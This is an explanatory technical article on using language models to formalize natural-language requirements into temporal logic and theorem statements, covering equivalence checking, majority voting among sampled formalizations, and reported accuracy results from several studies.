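# Agreement among Language-Model Formalizations of Natural-Language Requirements

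## What is a formalization of a requirement, and why ask a model for several?

A requirement is a sentence in ordinary language that states what a system must do or what a theorem claims. A formalization translates it into a formula or theorem statement in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and an exact rule for when each expression is true. Engineers formalize requirements so that a program can work with them, for instance by checking every possible behaviour of a controller against them. The translation is slow and takes training that few engineers have, so researchers increasingly use large language models to do it. They call this autoformalization, a term that people formalizing mathematics began using in 2018.

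A formalization is faithful when it has the meaning its author intended. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 papers in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* and included this condition in their definition. The output must be a valid expression of the formal language, and it must match the input in meaning by some stated criterion. They distinguish that criterion from the practical test used in its place, such as comparison with an expert's formula. They write that a full automatic check of the criterion "appears impossible even in principle" because the meaning of an English sentence isn't a formal object.

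### One sentence, three formulas

Much of the work on system requirements uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an endless sequence of states. Each state records which basic facts, or atomic propositions, hold at that moment. LTL has the ordinary connectives (∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and some operators for time:

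- G x ("always"): x holds now and at every later moment.
- F x ("eventually"): x holds now or at some later moment.
- x U y ("until"): y holds now or at some later moment, and x holds at every moment before that.
- x W y ("weak until"): the same, except that y may never come, in which case x holds forever. In symbols, x W y is (x U y) ∨ G x.

Below are three formulas that a person or a model might plausibly write for the requirement "after an alarm the door stays closed until a reset", with three traces on which to try them. The letter a stands for "the alarm sounds", c for "the door is closed" and r for "someone resets the system". Each pair of braces is one state, and a letter missing from the braces is false in that state.

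| Trace | G(a → (c U r)) | G(a → (c W r)) | a → (c W r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, c}, {c}, {r}, then { } forever | true | true | true |
| {a, c}, then {c} forever | false | true | true |
| { }, {a}, then { } forever | false | false | true |

On the middle trace, the alarm sounds, the door stays shut, and nobody ever resets the system. G(a → (c U r)) is false there because U requires r to happen eventually. G(a → (c W r)) is true because the door never opens. On the bottom trace, the alarm sounds at the second moment and the door stands open from then on, which any engineer would consider worse. Yet a → (c W r) is true there because, without a G in front, the formula concerns only the first moment, when there is no alarm.

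G(a → (c U r)) implies G(a → (c W r)), which implies a → (c W r), but neither implication holds in reverse. Which formula is faithful depends on what the requirement's author meant. If the reset is a button that a guard presses, most engineers would want W, so that the door controller does not fail the requirement when the guard never presses it. If the requirement also covers the guard's duty to press the button, they would want U. The English wording fits both. Hardly anyone would intend a → (c W r), but it is easy to write by accidentally leaving out the G.

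People do make these mistakes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers on LTL over two years. When translating English into LTL, a class of students got 47% of their answers wrong, and researchers who already knew the logic got 28% wrong. The most common mistake in these translations was a missing G. When reading formulas, half of the same class mistook U for W at least once.

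Language models translate the same kind of sentence. The prompt for *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), an early tool for turning free English into LTL, includes the example "Globally if a holds then c is true until b", which has the shape of the alarm requirement, and translates it with the strong U. The formula appears as G a -> c U b, with no brackets. By the usual convention, G binds tighter than the arrow, so it means (G a) → (c U b), which constrains only traces where a holds forever. Elsewhere in the *nl2spec* data, an expert expressed the weak until in words, "c holds until a holds or always c holds", and formalized it as (c U a) ∨ G c.

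Real requirements can signal the temporal operator less directly than the *nl2spec* example, which contained the word "until". One aerospace requirement studied in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used "unless" instead. It required the weighted average of a pair of inertial navigation units to hold until some terminating condition. GPT-4o translated the "unless" clause as a plain negation and left out the U operator.

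### Theorem statements

The other common target is a theorem statement in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle or Lean that checks every step of a formally written proof. A theorem statement lists variables with their types, then the assumptions, then the conclusion. The translation produces only the statement, so a person or a prover still has to supply the proof.

In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 four times for an Isabelle version of a simple problem: find the product of the recurring decimal 0.666… and 6. The answer is 4. All four outputs had the same structure, with two real numbers, an assumption fixing the value of each, and the conclusion that their product is 4. Two outputs correctly set the first number to 2/3. The other two set it to 0.66 and 0.6666. These two are well-formed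 Isabelle statements, but they are false, since 0.66 × 6, for example, is 3.96.

In that case an attempted proof would at least fail. Other errors are harder to notice. For a problem about the three roots of a cubic equation, GPT-4 replaced "r, s and t are the roots" with Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, but it omitted one of the formulas. The resulting statement was about triples of numbers that need not be the roots of the cubic in the problem. Li and colleagues also found mistakes in the reference statements of miniF2F, a standard collection of formalized competition problems that several groups of experts had already revised. So when a model's output doesn't match the reference, the model is not always wrong.

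### Well formed and unfaithful

A parser rejects a formula with a missing bracket. A type checker, the part of a proof assistant that tests whether the pieces of a statement fit together, rejects one that adds a number to a set. Neither checks whether a formula matches what the author meant, and all three alarm formulas pass both.

*LTLGuard* (2026) presents a pipeline for small open models that forces the output to obey LTL syntax and supplies relevant examples. With it, the share of valid formulas from Mistral-7B rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, while the share with the right meaning, judged by logical equivalence to an expected formula, rose from 7.1% to 38.5%. A larger model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, reached the same validity, and 67.1% of its formulas had the right meaning.

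Beyond checking syntax, one can discard formulas that no trace satisfies or that every trace satisfies, since neither kind can express a real constraint. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, used this check with a model they trained on more than 200,000 requirements. Of its formulas, 86% passed the check and 28% were equivalent to the reference. The 28% probably understates the system's accuracy somewhat, because a formula that captures another reasonable reading, such as one with W where the reference has U, is counted as wrong. Even so, more than half of the formulas passed the check without matching the reference.

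For theorem statements, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in the workshop paper *The Faithfulness Gap*, built a benchmark of 2,183 English and Lean pairs and labelled the statements that drifted from the original. Type checking flagged 41.2% of the drifted statements. This figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of drift, under which a drifted statement still type checks, so it is best taken as a sign that type checking misses much of the drift.

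Stronger models rarely make syntax errors, and their remaining errors are mostly in meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real specification documents, asked six models from 2025 for LTL formulas, and judged the 450 results by hand. They recorded 137 errors in the formulas they marked wrong (some formulas had several). Two were syntax errors, and the largest group, 32, were omissions of part of the requirement.

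An unfaithful formula causes harm in later steps, where nobody looks at the English any more. Greenman and colleagues write that if the user misunderstands the property, the tool will "blindly apply" it. For example, a monitor that enforces a → (c W r) on the door's software will let the door open during every alarm except one that sounds at the very start. A verifier given the same formula may well report that the software is correct, when it has only shown that the software satisfies the formula.

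Formulas can also serve as goals. Roboticists plan a robot's movements from LTL, and synthesis tools build a controller directly from a specification. A formula that is too strong does harm here too. If a synthesis tool works from G(a → (c U r)) and the controller can issue resets itself, the controller must issue one after every alarm, because the formula is false otherwise. The reset unlocks the door even if the danger has not passed, although the author wanted the door to stay locked.

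### Asking more than once

A language model writes one piece of text, or token, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly the same text. Above zero it picks at random, favouring the more probable tokens, and a higher temperature spreads the choice more widely. Li and colleagues used 0.7, which is why four requests for the recurring decimal gave four different texts.

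Two measures describe what comes of this. Pass@1 is the chance that a single output is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k outputs is. Researchers estimate both by drawing n candidates, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m. The fraction is the chance that k candidates picked from the n are all wrong. For the recurring decimal n is 4 and c is 2, so pass@1 is 1/2, pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, and pass@3 is 1, since any three of the four must include a correct one.

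In 2024, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's pass@10 was between 19.5 and 26.5 percentage points higher than its pass@1 on their two sets of competition problems, and that candidates beyond the tenth added little. So for roughly one problem in four or five, the model could produce a correct statement but a single request would not have produced it. Newer models still show a gap. In Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment, GPT 5.2 had the best pass@1, 0.83, which rose to 0.93 at pass@5, and the cheaper GPT 5-mini went from 0.63 to 0.87. The experiment had only 15 requirements, so 0.93 means 14 of them, and differences of a few points between models are not meaningful.

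This gap is the reason to choose among candidates, and it also limits how much choosing can help. A high pass@k is useful in practice only if somebody can recognize the correct candidate. Newcomb and Ochoa think pass@1 is the number that matters in industry, because picking the best of five formulas takes a developer who can read temporal logic, and such developers are scarce. An automatic selection method could close some of the gap without such a developer, but not when every candidate is wrong. Extra samples don't always solve that problem. On one of the 15 requirements, which permitted a manual override except under two conditions, only two of the six models produced any correct formula in five tries.

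Most of this research relies on a selection method that came from work on arithmetic problems. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, means sampling one model several times on the same problem and keeping the most common answer. Comparing answers to a word problem is trivial because each attempt ends in a number. Programs have no such final answer, so people who applied the idea to code ran the candidate programs on the same inputs and grouped those with the same outputs.

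Formalizations can't be reliably compared by running tests or matching text. Li and colleagues point out that a theorem statement comes with no test cases, and that two correct versions may differ in something as superficial as variable names. They instead used automated provers to find which candidates are logically equivalent, and scored each candidate by the size of its group. Cosler and colleagues had already used a simpler vote for LTL in 2023, running the model several times and giving the winning translation a confidence score.

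Voting works well for arithmetic because a sum has one right answer and many unrelated ways to get it wrong, so wrong answers tend not to agree with each other. It is far less clear that this holds for wrong formalizations. A model that translates every "until" as U would return G(a → (c U r)) for the alarm requirement ten times out of ten, in varied notation, even if the engineer meant W. The question is therefore when agreement among formalizations is evidence that they are faithful.

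## How does a program decide that two formalizations mean the same thing?

To count votes among formalizations, a program needs a test for whether two of them agree. Comparing their text would miss some agreements. For example, G(a → (c U r)) and G(¬a ∨ (c U r)) are different strings, but they hold on exactly the same traces because "if a then x" means the same as "not a, or x". Researchers therefore test for logical equivalence, which means that neither formula can hold without the other. A program can in principle always decide this for temporal logic, but for theorem statements it can only search for a proof, which it may not find.

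### Temporal logic

Let φ and ψ be two LTL formulas. The program checks whether any trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, and then whether any trace satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ. If no trace satisfies either conjunction, the formulas are equivalent. This reduces equivalence to satisfiability, the question of whether a formula is true on at least one trace.

To answer each question, the program builds a Büchi automaton, a finite graph that reads a trace one moment at a time. Each arrow in the graph carries a condition on the atomic propositions, and the automaton can follow the arrow only if the current moment meets that condition. Some nodes are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if some route through the graph visits an accepting node infinitely often. The construction guarantees that the automaton accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true.

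In the alarm example, let φ be G(a → (c U r)) and ψ be G(a → (c W r)). An automaton for ψ ∧ ¬φ needs only three nodes:

- Idle, the starting node: no alarm is waiting for a reset.
- Waiting: an alarm has sounded and the door must stay closed. A reset leads back to idle.
- Abandoned, the accepting node: an alarm has sounded and no reset will ever come. The only arrow out of this node leads straight back to it, on condition that c is true and r is false.

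When a and c are true and r is false, the automaton can go from idle to either waiting or abandoned. A formula is satisfiable if its automaton has a path from the start to an accepting node and a cycle from that node back to itself. Here the path is one step long and the cycle is a single arrow. The conditions along the way give the trace {a, c} and then {c} forever, which is the trace that separated the two formulas in the earlier table. For φ ∧ ¬ψ there is no such cycle, since c U r always implies c W r. The two searches therefore show that the formulas differ and that φ is stronger, and they produce a trace that satisfies ψ but not φ.

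Building the automaton is the slow step, because its size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The formula for a single sentence is short, so this rarely matters in a vote.

Spot, a free software library for LTL, does all this. Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* shows a one-line command that confirms (a U b) U a is equivalent to b U a, which few people would see at a glance. Spot's web page also has a tab for comparing two formulas. According to *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, the tab returns traces that distinguish the formulas when such traces exist.

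### Ten samples, counted two ways

Suppose an engineer asks a model ten times to write a formula for "after an alarm the door stays closed until a reset" and gets the outputs below. The samples are invented.

| Output | Samples | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G(a → (c U r)) | 2 | strong until |
| G(¬a ∨ (c U r)) | 2 | strong until |
| G(a → (c W r)) | 3 | weak until |
| a → (c W r) | 2 | weak until, at the first moment only |
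| G(a → (c U r) | 1 | none, since a bracket is missing |

The parser rejects the last sample. The other nine contain four different strings, so the program has at most six pairs to compare, with two satisfiability checks for each. Weak until has the most votes, three, if the program counts identical strings. Grouping equivalent formulas puts the two spellings of strong until in one class with four votes, so strong until wins instead.

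Counting by meaning makes the tally of the model's outputs accurate, but neither count shows which formula the requirement's author intended. If the author meant weak until, counting by meaning selects the wrong formula. A single sample going the other way would also reverse the result. Finally, the vote counts the three classes as unrelated, although strong until implies weak until, which implies the version without G.

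### Numerical constraints

Many requirements are about quantities, such as temperatures or delays. A language model can translate these requirements into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. The equivalence check works as it does for LTL. Given constraints A and B, the solver looks for values that satisfy A ∧ ¬B, then for values that satisfy B ∧ ¬A. If none exist in either case, A and B are equivalent.

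For example, "the temperature stays below 100 degrees" could be formalized as t < 100 or t ≤ 99. These are equivalent if t is a whole number. If t is a real number, the solver will return a counterexample such as t = 99.5, which satisfies only the first. So the verdict can depend on the type of t, which the English sentence doesn't specify.

A solver can also answer "unknown" or run out of time. With linear constraints it would eventually reach an answer, but when a formula multiplies integer variables, no algorithm can decide every case, so no time limit is always long enough. A timeout is not evidence for or against equivalence, but a voting program must still decide whether to group the two candidates. If it groups only candidates that the solver has proved equivalent, a timeout has the same effect as a proven difference.

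### Theorem statements

Li and colleagues, whose four GPT-4 translations of the recurring-decimal problem appeared earlier, split each theorem statement into its premises P and its conclusion Q. They call two statements equivalent if P₁ is equivalent to P₂ and Q₁ is equivalent to Q₂. This is stricter than requiring that P₁ → Q₁ and P₂ → Q₂ be equivalent. For example, "if P then Q" and "if not Q then not P" are equivalent as wholes, but their premises differ. The definition also assumes that the premises do not contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. A program can test for a contradiction by replacing the conclusion with 0 = 1 and trying to prove the new statement.

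The two correct translations of the decimal problem differ in their variable names, with x and y in one and a and b in the other. A prover won't match them up by itself, and trying every pairing of n variables takes n! attempts. When the conclusion is an equation or inequality, Li and colleagues avoid pairing altogether. They introduce a new variable α for the quantity in the conclusion, so that the two statements become

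(x = 2/3 ∧ y = 6 ∧ α = x·y − 4) → α = 0

(a = 2/3 ∧ b = 6 ∧ α = a·b − 4) → α = 0.

The old variables now only determine α, which has the same name in both statements. Both sets of premises reduce to α = 0, so the statements are equivalent. With 0.66 in place of 2/3, the premises give α = −0.04, and with 0.6666 they give α = −0.0004. The four candidates therefore form one class of two and two classes of one, and the correct translation is selected because it belongs to the largest class.

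For other conclusions, such as "2 divides 4ⁿ", Li and colleagues pair the variables by bipartite matching, which means treating the two sets of variables as two sides of a graph and looking for the best way to join each variable on one side to one on the other. They score each pair by edit distance, the number of characters one has to change to turn one name into the other, and try only the few best matchings. This works well when names are informative, but all single letters are equally far apart. In the paper's example, about 4 raised to the sum of five positive integers, that does no harm because the five numbers are interchangeable. (Both of GPT-4's versions leave out "positive", so both are false when all five numbers are zero. Comparing them with each other can't bring that out.)

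Whether two statements match can depend on how their variables are paired. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares "if x > 0 then x + y > 0" with "if b > 0 then a + b > 0", over the natural numbers. These match if x is paired with b and y with a, but not if x is paired with a. Yu and colleagues try every permitted pairing and require the same one to work for both the premises and the conclusion.

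Li and colleagues worked in Isabelle. For Lean, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, provide two checks that need no language model. Both assume one statement as if it were a proved theorem, try to derive the other from it, and then do the same in reverse. BEq_L makes a single attempt with `exact?`, a Lean command that searches for a fact that closes the goal, and allows it to use only the assumed statement. BEq+ begins with that attempt and, if it fails, goes on to two more:

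- It matches the conclusion of the assumed statement to the goal, and then tries to show that the assumed statement's premises follow from the premises of the other.
- It derives the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact and tries to finish the proof from there with a fixed list of automatic commands.

Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq_L and BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, their collection of 3,752 machine translations, each paired with a reference formalization and labelled by people as faithful or not. BEq_L accepted only 30.9% of the pairs labelled as equivalent, but all of its acceptances were correct. BEq+ accepted 48.3%, and 98.0% of its acceptances were correct.

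### When the prover misses an equivalence

When the program fails to prove that two equivalent formulas are equivalent, it splits their class. In the ten invented samples, a timeout between the two spellings of strong until would leave two classes of two, and weak until would become the largest class. Only meanings that the model writes in more than one way can be split, so failed proofs put those meanings at a disadvantage, whether or not they are faithful to the requirement.

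Some of the misses that Li and colleagues report look absurd. The checker could not prove that a statement containing 4^n was equivalent to the same statement with spaces around the ^ sign, apparently because Isabelle inferred different types for the two 4s. Other misses are more defensible. In one, the two statements used different power operators, ^ for whole-number exponents and powr for real ones. These give the same results for positive numbers, but Isabelle defines them differently, and neither statement restricted its variables to positive numbers.

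It is hard to say how often this happens. Mohammad and Sheikh gave Lean 30 seconds for each implication and estimate that it left about 7% of the provable ones undecided. Since an equivalence needs two implications, Lean would miss between 7% and 14% of equivalences. The recall of BEq+ suggests a much worse rate, but part of the shortfall comes from the test labels. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the one above) reviewed ProofNetVerif's test pairs and changed 102 labels from equivalent to not equivalent, which raised the measured recall of BEq+ from 48.8% to 61.8%. Most of those changes concerned pairs that their own tools had rejected, so the review may favor strict checkers. But Yu and colleagues separately audited the whole collection and also rejected 340 of its 1,127 "equivalent" labels.

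Transitivity repairs some splits, because a program that proves A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C can group A with C without a direct proof. It also lets the program skip some comparisons, which matters because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, from 45 pairs for ten candidates to 1,225 for fifty and nearly half a million for a thousand. Poiroux and colleagues tested other selection methods on up to 1,000 samples but grouped by equivalence on at most 50.

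Li and colleagues tested whether a better prover would change the outcome of the vote among GPT-4's translations. Their full checker uses twelve Isabelle proof methods, one of which can run for 300 seconds, and two SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC5. They compared it with a reduced version that uses only two basic methods, `auto` and `simp`. The full checker found 2.33 equivalences per problem on average and the reduced one 2.13. (The paper gives the two numbers the other way round, but says that the full version proved more.) The accuracy of the chosen translations barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that the additional equivalences were too few to affect the scores much. This is some evidence that a simple prover is good enough for GPT-4's translations of competition problems. It is weaker evidence about how a perfect prover would affect the vote, because both checkers may have missed the same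 difficult equivalences.

### When true statements count as the same

A stronger prover also creates a problem, because it can prove two theorem statements equivalent even when they mean different things. An LTL formula can be true on some traces and false on others, so two formulas are equivalent only if they agree on every trace. In a theorem statement, "for all" or "there exists" governs each variable, so the statement as a whole is either true or false. Any two true statements are therefore equivalent, and so are any two false ones. Yu and colleagues give the extreme example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Both now have proofs in Lean, so Lean can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the assumption and citing the proof of the conclusion.

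With a strong enough prover, a vote based on whole-statement equivalence would sort the candidates into two classes, true and false, apart from the rare statement that Lean's axioms leave undecided. We would learn only whether most candidates are true. In the recurring-decimal example, the versions with 0.66 and 0.6666 are both false, so they would form one class and tie with the two correct translations.

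The same thing can happen between candidates that look alike. Mohammad and Sheikh start from the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning there is one point x where f(x) is at least f(y) for every y. If a translation swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y there is some x where f(x) is at least f(y), which is trivially true because x can be y. Both statements are provable, so they are equivalent.

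Comparing premises and conclusions separately prevents many of these mergers, but not all. Li and colleagues point out that their own check counts the correct translation of the decimal problem as equivalent to "4 = 4". This happens because of the new variable α. The premise for "4 = 4" is α = 4 − 4, which also reduces to α = 0, and this keeps nothing of the decimal or the multiplication. A model could well produce something like "4 = 4", since Li and colleagues observed that models tend to do a step or two of the reasoning while translating. In a vote, the trivial candidate would add to the count for the correct class, and the program might then return it as that class's representative. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues also score each candidate by back-translation, which means translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original.

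BEq+ has the same weakness, because the automatic commands that finish its proofs can sometimes prove the goal from the library without using the assumed statement. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues built 50 pairs of statements that differ in meaning, for instance by adding an extra claim or substituting an unrelated true fact, and BEq+ accepted 44 of them. Yu and colleagues built 50 pairs of unrelated provable statements, and BEq+ accepted 94–96% of them, depending on the prover it used. Both sets were designed to provoke the error. Of the 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs that people had labelled as not equivalent, BEq+ accepted 2 in its default form and 16 with a stronger prover, GPT-5.6 Luna, which is still below 1%.

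Both groups propose a narrower relation. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues allow one statement to turn into another only through steps such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from Lean's library, and their program checks whether the finished proof used the other statement. Yu and colleagues compare premises with premises and conclusions with conclusions, or, if there are no premises, the two sides of each equation. Their program returns "inconclusive" when the proof search fails, instead of treating the statements as different. Neither program accepted any of the pairs built to fool BEq+.

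A strict check can miss real equivalences, however. Of the 787 pairs that Yu and colleagues judged equivalent, their program accepted between 56% and 59% and declared about 32% different, mostly because it could not match up the variables or their roles. A vote would split each pair declared different into separate classes. Both papers use their checks to grade translations against a trusted reference, so the effect of this trade-off on a vote remains untested.

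### Different vocabularies

So far the candidates for the alarm requirement have all used the letters a, c and r. If one sample writes G(alarm → (closed U reset)) and another writes G(a → (c U r)), a solver will report that they are different, because it treats "alarm" and "a" as unrelated variables and can easily find a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. If every sample invents its own names, every candidate is in its own class and the vote is useless.

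Renaming is not always enough. If one sample uses "closed" and another uses "open", the program has to replace "closed" with "not open". The program also can't accept every renaming that makes two formulas equivalent. G(a → F r) means that every alarm is eventually followed by a reset, and G(r → F a) means that every reset is eventually followed by an alarm. Swapping a and r turns one formula into the other, so a program that accepted any renaming would treat them as the same requirement. The program has to match names by their meaning, which the solver can't check.

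The usual solution is to give the model a fixed list of propositions before it translates, though it can still pick the wrong one for a phrase. Another is to have a language model judge whether two formulas mean the same thing, since it can interpret the proposition names, but this loses the guarantee a solver provides. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) used such judges to score translations into ATL, a relative of LTL that describes what groups of agents can bring about. The strongest proprietary models were the least reliable judges. They rejected faithful paraphrases of the reference formula, including some they had written themselves. An older open model, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed best with the human experts.

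## How much does choosing the most common version improve theorem statements?

Choosing the most common version improves theorem statements modestly. Li and colleagues found that picking a candidate from the largest group of equivalent ones raised GPT-4's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on one set of competition problems and by 8.2 on another. Poiroux and colleagues, who worked in Lean and drew far more candidates per problem, got most of their improvement from the simpler step of discarding every candidate that failed the type checker before choosing among the rest.

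### Scoring ten candidates

For each problem, the program of Li and colleagues takes four steps:

1. It draws ten candidates from the model at temperature 0.7, using a prompt with eight worked examples.
2. It sorts the candidates into equivalence classes with automated provers. Each candidate gets a class-size score, s_sym, which is the number of candidates in its class.
3. It has a language model translate each candidate back into English. Each candidate gets a similarity score, s_sem, for how close this back-translation is to the original problem.
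4. It combines the two scores and returns the candidate with the highest total.

The similarity score uses BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The program compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

To combine the scores, the program first divides each one by its sum over all ten candidates:

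ŝ_sym = s_sym / Σ s_sym and ŝ_sem = s_sem / Σ s_sem.

It then computes

score = α log ŝ_sym + (1 − α) log ŝ_sem,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the scores and a weighted sum of their squares, but the logarithmic version worked over a wider range of α. On MATH, one of their two problem sets, any α between about 0.32 and 0.6 did well, and they settled on 0.5.

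At α = 0.5, the program ranks candidates by the product s_sym × s_sem. Dividing by the sum subtracts the same constant from every candidate's logarithm, and the factor of one half is the same for all, so neither affects the order. A candidate from a class of four with similarity 0.90 scores 3.6, and a candidate from a class of three with similarity 0.95 scores 2.85. The candidate from the smaller class would rank first only if its similarity were more than a third higher than the other's.

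The similarity scores of ten back-translations of one problem probably don't differ enough to outweigh a difference in class size, so the larger class should usually win. Similarity breaks ties between classes and determines which member of the winning class is returned, so the method can avoid returning a trivial "4 = 4" from a correct class. If no two candidates are equivalent, every class has one member and the choice depends only on similarity.

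The argument for back-translation is that language models translate formal statements into English more reliably than they translate English into formal statements, so a poor match usually means a poor candidate. The comparison is the weaker step because, as Li and colleagues concede, changing a single symbol can completely change a statement's meaning while barely changing its embedding. Back-translation can also remove differences between formal statements. For example, Isabelle's two power operators, `^` and `powr`, both become "power" in English.

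### What the vote gained

Li and colleagues tested the method on 400 random problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on all 488 problems of miniF2F. MATH has no reference formalizations, so they checked those outputs by hand. For miniF2F, they counted an output as correct if their provers could show it equivalent to the reference.

The researchers' baseline also selected one of the candidates. When a model's output probabilities were available, it picked the most probable candidate. They weren't available for GPT-4 and Codex, so the researchers asked those models to rank their own candidates. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the top choice was correct.

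| Model | MATH, baseline | MATH, class size | miniF2F, baseline | miniF2F, class size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 18.1 | 26.7 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Llemma-34B | 33.4 | 41.1 | 21.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Codex | 43.8 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 41.1 |

Choosing by class size beat the baseline in all ten comparisons, by 1.6 to 10.7 points. For GPT-4, adding the similarity score gained 3.3 more points on MATH and 2.5 on miniF2F, reaching 45.3% and 43.6%. The MATH gain may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose α using the MATH results. They did not tune it on miniF2F. Choosing by similarity alone beat the baseline by only 2 points on each set.

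Another method kept whichever candidates a prover could prove. It did much worse than GPT-4's own ranking, with 24.5% on MATH and 24.6% on miniF2F, because the provers were too weak to prove most of the correct statements.

Li and colleagues ran no significance tests, citing the cost of evaluation, but we can roughly judge significance from the counts. A paired test compares the number of problems that only one method got right with the number that only the other got right. On miniF2F, GPT-4's gain from class size is about 40 problems. That would just pass the usual 5% threshold even if the two methods had never been right on the same problem, and in reality they must have overlapped a lot. On MATH, the gain is 18 problems, which passes only if the methods had different results on fewer than about 85 of the 400 problems, and that seems likely but isn't certain.

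The miniF2F results also call for caution because the same provers formed the classes and graded the results. If the provers handle a correct candidate badly, it ends up alone in its class and is also graded wrong, which makes large classes look more accurate than they are. I expect this effect to exaggerate the gains on miniF2F. GPT-4's gain is larger there than on MATH, but Mistral's and DeepSeek's are smaller, so the effect can't be the main factor.

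The combined score improved on the baseline by 7.8 points on MATH and 10.7 on miniF2F, but perfect selection would have gained much more. If the baseline is close to pass@1, the combined score left roughly half or more of the gap between GPT-4's pass@1 and pass@10 unclosed.

A person could also use the scores to decide which candidates to read first. The researchers estimate that ordering GPT-4's candidates by the combined score reduced the number someone would need to check by 17.7% on MATH and 21.9% on miniF2F, compared with the baseline order. Their formula counts zero readings for a problem whose first candidate is correct, and only one for a problem with no correct candidate, where a person would have to read all ten. The percentages therefore don't directly measure the time saved.

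### Harder problems

MATH grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. These are GPT-4's results by level, again as percentages of problems with a correct top choice:

| Level | Problems | Baseline | Class size | Class size and similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37 | 64.8 | 67.5 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 70 | 44.2 | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 91 | 48.3 | 57.1 | 53.8 |
| 4 | 91 | 26.3 | 34.0 | 40.6 |
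| 5 | 111 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

Of the 18 problems that choosing by class size gained overall, eight were at level 3, seven at level 4 and none at level 5. A possible explanation is that voting fails when too many candidates make the same mistake. If three of ten candidates are in the correct class and the seven wrong ones all differ from each other, the correct class wins. If five of the seven make the same mistake, the vote returns that mistake, and drawing more samples makes this outcome more likely. The second case should be more common on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

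However, voting helped at level 4, where the baseline was almost as low (26.3%) as at level 5 (24.3%), so GPT-4 usually being wrong can't be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that at level 5 there was often no correct candidate to choose. Li and colleagues observe that for some problems GPT-4 never produces a correct statement, however many times they ask, because it doesn't know the relevant definitions in Isabelle's library. Separating the two explanations would require pass@10 and the size of the largest wrong class at each level, which the accuracy table doesn't include.

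These differences are also small enough that they are probably noise. A net change of zero among 111 problems could mean that the vote changed nothing, or that it fixed ten answers and broke ten others. In the second case, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to +8 points, which includes a gain as large as the one at level 4, where the vote gained only seven problems. Adding the similarity score lost three problems at level 3, although it helped at every other level.

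### Filtering or agreement?

Poiroux and colleagues designed their experiments in a way that lets us measure the parts separately. They drew 50 candidates per problem at temperature 0.7 and cleaned up the text, cutting off any proof the model had added and replacing the theorem's name with a placeholder. They then ran Lean's type checker, discarded the candidates it rejected, and picked one of the survivors by one of four rules:

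- Random choice.
- Majority voting, which here means the most common string.
- Self-BLEU, which picks the most typical text. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and the rule picks the candidate with the highest total BLEU score against all the others.
- Symbolic equivalence, the rule of Li and colleagues, with BEq+ as the test.

They graded the results by hand on ProofNet#, their corrected version of a set of 371 undergraduate exercises. They had found mistakes in 118 of the original reference statements. These are the percentages of correct statements on the test half. "Greedy" means a single output at temperature zero, with no filter.

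| Model | Greedy | Filter, random choice | Filter, majority | Filter, Self-BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 3.3 | 13.6 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Llemma-7B | 10.9 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 29.3 |
| Llemma-34B | 12.5 | 19.6 | 27.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 |

For GPT-4o, filtering and then choosing at random scored 11.9 points higher than the greedy output, and choosing by agreement added at most 2.2 more, about four problems. For the two Llemma models, choosing by agreement added roughly 8 points, about as much as the filter did. For Llama3-8B, Self-BLEU did worse than random choice.

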